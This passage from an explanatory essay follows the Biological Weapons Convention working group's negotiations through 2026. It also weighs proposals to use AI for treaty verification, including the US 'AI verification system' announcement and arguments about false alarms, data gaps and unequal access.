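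Projects under the cooperation mechanism would depend on voluntary donations, and delegates disagree about who may give. In August 2026 the United States objected to accepting donors that are not states parties, a restriction that would exclude the European Union as an institution. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that every other delegation that spoke in that debate wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the European Union could not. Delegates had also argued in February over whether large donors should be able to observe the mechanism's steering group. Some feared that observing would give donors too much influence, while others feared that donors would give less if they could not observe.

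In her writing, Lentzos leans towards the pragmatic and incremental camps. She and Littlewood credit these camps with much of the group's progress and describe Russia as the state "most determined to live in the past". Her method of testing measures one at a time resembles the incremental approach, but like many of the pragmatists, she also hopes that the tested parts will eventually form a binding agreement. In the 2024 article, she does not commit to the opt-in model, which she and Littlewood raise as a question, or to the organisation that the United States proposed.

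### From the hopes of 2024 to the last session

In December 2024, Littlewood and Lentzos thought the group could deliver recommendations on the two mechanisms "early in 2025", though they added that it would be "easier to fail than succeed". The session that ended on 13 December produced no recommendations. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) then scheduled the next session for August 2025, so the group had no formal meeting in early 2025 at which it could deliver recommendations.

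In October 2025 the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, circulated a complete draft report. The Review Conference had asked the group to finish by the end of that year if possible, but the December session closed with delegates only on page 21 of a 29-page draft and about half of the text agreed. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Richard Guthrie complained that Iran had repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation supported. Since 2022, Russia had also limited the annual meetings of states parties to procedural matters by objecting to the rules on observers.

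Negotiations sped up in 2026. The agreed share of the draft rose from roughly 60 to 75 per cent during a week in February and reached 93.5 per cent by the end of the August session. That figure includes both text that delegates had accepted in a formal meeting, highlighted in green, and text they had accepted only in informal talks, highlighted in yellow. Neither kind binds anyone until the group adopts the whole report. On the first day of the August session, several delegations declined to confirm yellow passages, to Meyer's visible frustration. The percentages are also based on word count, and a government can block the report over a single sentence.

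By then, states had agreed on most of the compliance section, though it would not create a verification system. Under the October 2025 version, states would set up another open working group to develop measures for "detecting and deterring non-compliance". The group would study visits, compulsory declarations, rapid investigations of alleged violations and a possible new organisation. States could run voluntary trials with industry and report the results, an approach close to Lentzos's own method. The group would again decide by consensus and would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, expected in 2032, unless states called a special conference sooner.

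This helps to explain why the 2024 forecast was wrong about the order of events as well as the timing. Littlewood and Lentzos expected early agreement on the mechanisms because their design was the most advanced, whereas the verification debate was still abstract. But the mechanisms would be bodies with members, budgets and powers, and governments fought over each of these. They could agree more easily to keep talking about verification. In August 2026 governments had still not settled the cooperation fund, the wording on sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting or which decisions would require consensus.

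Guthrie identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions. The two countries' ministers had met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more closely in forums including the BWC. The United States was also an obstacle on particular points. Besides its objection to outside donors, it questioned references to legally binding measures and opposed wording on the regional and gender balance of scientific advisers. On the last morning, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a compromise on CBMs. Delegates accepted an updated text that afternoon.

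Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in his farewell speech that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie reports that individual delegates were already wondering whether another forum would serve better, and he suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of attacks and scientific advice for them, but it would help little with suspected production. It also has no equivalent of Article X, so developing countries would lose their main bargaining point.

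The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days left to agree on the report. In a video address that day, Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to "reach consensus on the report this week" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Even if they agreed, the report would only contain recommendations, which the Tenth Review Conference would have to adopt in 2027, again by consensus.

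## Artificial intelligence as a risk to the treaty and as a monitoring tool

The draft report before the delegates would create a standing body to advise states parties on what scientific developments mean for the treaty. Lentzos supports this because she thinks the ban already covers weapons made with new technology, but the institutions around it have not kept up with that technology.

### A broad ban with slow institutions

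Lentzos's 2019 paper for UNIDIR listed artificial intelligence (AI) among the enabling technologies that were changing biology. In 2022 she co-wrote a paper on how people could misuse AI developed for drug discovery. Her chapter in the SIPRI Yearbook 2026, *Biological weapons and health security threats*, groups AI with synthetic biology and laboratory automation. She writes that together they are expanding the scale, speed and accessibility of the life sciences, with more potential for both benefit and harm. In her view, governments face the difficulty of adapting systems "largely designed for a different technological era" while building trust. She does not call for a new ban.

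The existing ban is broad because it depends on purpose. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a competition paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, applies this to AI. A pathogen designed with AI, produced in an automated laboratory or made with a chatbot's help is still a biological agent, and Article I covers it if the purpose is hostile.

*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, is less confident about the treaty's wording. It points out that people can now move sensitive capabilities as genetic sequence data, written protocols or scripts for laboratory robots, and can hire remote laboratories to do the work. Article III forbids a state to help another state make biological weapons "in any way", which could include sending it a file, but the treaty has no procedure for detecting such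 transfers. The two papers are compatible on this point, and both fit Lentzos's diagnosis.

Companies and universities also do much of the relevant work, and the treaty applies to them only through the national laws that Article IV requires. In many countries those laws are limited. Lentzos and four co-authors note that a large share of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research. This is one of the main concerns in *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025).

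AI could damage the treaty even if nobody uses it to build a weapon. The title of NTI's September 2026 commentary *Trump-Xi Summit* suggests that "perception, not capability" may drive the risk. This resembles Lentzos's older worry that rivals may misread biodefence work.

A body that looked only at AI would also miss other biological threats. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover the full range, including threats to agriculture and materiel.

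### A standing body for scientific advice

Littlewood and Lentzos described the proposed science and technology mechanism as it stood in 2024. An advisory group would be open to all states parties, a subcommittee of up to 30 members would do more focused work, and temporary working groups would address questions that needed particular expertise. The mechanism would look for both dangers and technologies that could help states implement the treaty.

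By August 2026 the names in the draft had changed to Review Group and Reporting Committee, which seem to keep the division between a wide forum and a small body. On the last day of that month's session, CBW Events reports, delegates agreed on the paragraph setting out the Review Group's topics and on three paragraphs about who would sit on the Reporting Committee. They also agreed that if a seat fell vacant between elections, states parties would meet "informally" to choose a replacement, because a formal meeting costs money.

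The mechanism depends on agreement on the whole report, so agreement on these paragraphs did not create it. The unsettled questions about the annual meeting's powers and the use of consensus could also affect what happens to the scientists' advice. A government that dislikes a finding might be able to stop the other members from acting on it, even if it could not stop the scientists from reaching it.

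Saric, Lentzos and their co-authors compare the proposed mechanism to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. They think it could draw on people who already work between science and security, such as experts on the roster of the Secretary-General's Mechanism and attendees of Spiez Convergence, a conference held every two years in Switzerland.

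The mechanism is part of their wider call for science diplomacy, by which they mean using scientific cooperation and expertise to build trust between states. They also want more training for laboratories and diplomats, better public communication to counter disinformation, and scientists who take more responsibility for how others might use their work.

Their best evidence is from Kenya. In 2024 some of the co-authors helped organise a workshop there with Switzerland, and Kenya for the first time involved scientists and laboratory managers from 37 institutions in preparing its CBM report. Botswana, which submitted its first report in 2022, now helps its neighbours with theirs. These examples show that technical help can get more countries to report. They are less relevant to the disputes between Russia and the West, whose governments have plenty of scientists but distrust each other.

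### The American proposal and its reception

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would bring other countries together to enforce the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had resisted verification proposals since it rejected the protocol in 2001, so the announcement surprised specialists. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

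The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. Trump introduced the passage by blaming "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic. The origin of the pandemic is disputed, and the accusation is unlikely to have helped persuade China that the system would be neutral.

At the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, the United States encouraged other countries to join the initiative, as Lentzos records in her yearbook chapter. On 15 December, four American departments held a lunchtime event for delegates in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments compile their CBM reports, flag potentially problematic research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. He turned to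 verification in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

Jean Pascal Zanders, who has followed the treaty's meetings for 29 years, described the event in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. He had expected a working paper or a concept note, but the United States had submitted neither. When a representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would establish that AI verification worked and keep confidence in it from eroding, the speakers avoided the question. They mostly presented on preparing for outbreaks or developing medicines. Zanders concluded that the president had no concrete system in mind.

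Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had published a more hopeful view eleven days before the event. He agreed that AI would not solve verification, but he thought specialists were wrong to criticize the technical details, because the speech was a political signal from a government that had long been reluctant. He suggested that diplomats could keep the United States interested by proposing projects that suited it. For instance, it could supply AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and CBM reports, which would serve both Article X and American exporters.

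Zanders's own account gives Fluegel some support, though on the substance Zanders's doubts have held up better than Fluegel's hopes. Zanders could recall only three earlier occasions when an American official of that rank had addressed a BWC meeting, so the speech had attracted attention in Washington. But it had not led to a proposal that other governments could negotiate. Three months after the Geneva event, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) found in their SIPRI study *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that AI-enabled verification had not moved beyond exploratory discussion within the BWC.

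NTI also welcomed the president's announcement and was planning its own pilot project to look for signals of high-risk or illicit activity. It wanted AI to be part of a broader strategy that included better CBMs, a stronger secretariat and a regular review of science and technology.

### What Lentzos thinks AI can do

Lentzos addressed the subject in a statement that Emma Ohlson of Pace University read to the disarmament committee on 17 October 2025. Without mentioning Trump, Lentzos welcomed the renewed interest in verification and said AI could help to identify patterns in life-science research and production, find anomalies in data streams and analyse open sources. She thought it could do this without compromising legitimate research or commercial secrets.

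She argued that verification would still need good declarations, consultation between governments and, when necessary, site visits, and that AI could "augment, but not replace" the people and institutions that do this work. She also wanted governments to decide what a verification mechanism is for before choosing the tools, whereas the American proposal had started from a tool.

Her evidence was a 2025 study by King's College London, her own university, and VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification. The study asked what emerging technologies and disciplines could contribute to verifying the BWC. Those she cited were:

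- microbial forensics, which compares biological samples to work out where a microbe came from
- remote sensing, such as satellite imagery
- open-source analysis, which uses published and other publicly available information

The study found that such methods could strengthen remote monitoring and make inspectors more confident about what they identify and analyse on site. It also concluded that no single measure can ensure compliance. The VEREX experts reached much the same conclusion in 1993, when the available technology was far weaker.

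James Revill of UNIDIR differs from Lentzos mainly in emphasis, giving more weight to the obstacles. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, argued that members had to overcome several hurdles before they could use any new method, whatever its merit. They needed a clear concept of verification, and the method had to be politically feasible and affordable. After Trump's speech, Revill was among the commentators who suggested uses for AI but urged caution.

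Others have reached similar conclusions. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that AI cannot replace human judgement in decisions about compliance. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that an AI system cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to, though it could improve how they compare information.

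### How an anomaly would need explaining

Suppose a country's CBM report lists 60 staff at a high-containment laboratory and the next year's lists 95, while the number of papers the laboratory publishes falls by half. A program that compares the two reports with scientific databases flags the site.

More staff and fewer publications could result from a secret weapons project, a merger of two institutes, a vaccine contract with confidentiality terms, an outbreak that kept everyone too busy to write, or a new official's decision to include cleaners in the staff count. The program cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither could a more capable one if its data lacked the deciding facts.

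An analyst would first check for errors in translation or data entry. If the change was real, another government could ask about it privately or call a consultative meeting under Article V. The country might then produce a staff list and a contract, and invite visitors to see the new vaccine unit. Consistent answers to the visitors' questions would reduce the concern. If the country refused to explain, other governments would have more reason for suspicion, but still no proof. Someone has to decide at each step whether an answer is good enough.

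False alarms would be common because violations are rare. A system might monitor 1,000 laboratories, one of which hides weapons work. If it had a 90 per cent chance of flagging that laboratory and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 50 innocent laboratories, and any given flagged laboratory would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being the guilty one. These numbers are invented, and nobody can supply the real ones because there are too few confirmed weapons programmes to test a system on. Such a system could still help decide where to ask questions, but it would be dangerous to base accusations on it, particularly when governments already make false accusations.

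### Data, secrecy and unequal access

The example assumes that the country filed two reports, but according to Smith and colleagues, 53 of the 189 states parties filed none between 2020 and mid-2025. Some reports arrive as scanned documents or free text and are hard to compare. AI can convert these into a common format, but it cannot supply missing reports. The SIPRI study also finds that a lack of staff and continuity explains more of the failure to report than political resistance does. A system that treated missing reports as suspicious would therefore mostly flag poor countries with overworked officials.

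Open sources such as research databases, genomic data and social media have different gaps. They are incomplete and easy to misread out of context. They also reveal more about countries that publish a lot than about those that do not, so an open society could generate more alarms than a closed one. Smith and colleagues add that the BWC has no body or agreed procedure through which states could assess or contest an AI system's findings. They warn that without shared standards for the data and the models, AI could amplify disagreement.

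Lentzos expects that AI can protect confidential work, which is plausible but untested in this field. Other sectors use cryptographic methods that let parties compare encrypted or aggregated data without revealing all of it, but BWC members have no common rules for such comparisons. Even metadata, such as a file's date and author, can be sensitive, and a shared database of laboratory records would attract hackers and spies.

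Access would also be unequal, because many developing countries lack the computing power and specialists that rich countries have to run these tools and challenge their results. Fluegel's idea of exporting American AI would narrow that gap, but some governments would then depend on American software to describe their own laboratories. China, Iran and Russia already insist on procedures that all members have agreed, so they would be unlikely to accept a judgement from a system that the United States controlled.

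The most practical use of AI in the SIPRI study is much more modest than the one Trump proposed. A government could run AI on its own records before submitting a CBM report, to catch mistakes such as a laboratory dropped from the list or a law cited under the wrong number. Officials would check each result and remain responsible for the report. This could save small offices time and reduce the number of innocent discrepancies that other states have to ask about. It would not expose deliberate deception, because a government could use the same tool to make a false report more consistent. No government is known to have used AI for this purpose, although customs and financial authorities do comparable work with it.

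In 2024, Littlewood and Lentzos suggested how states might introduce such tools. The science and technology mechanism would assess a promising tool, the cooperation mechanism would pay for a trial, and any interested state could adopt the tool if the trial went well. This would fit Lentzos's preference for testing measures on a small scale. Both mechanisms still exist only in the draft.
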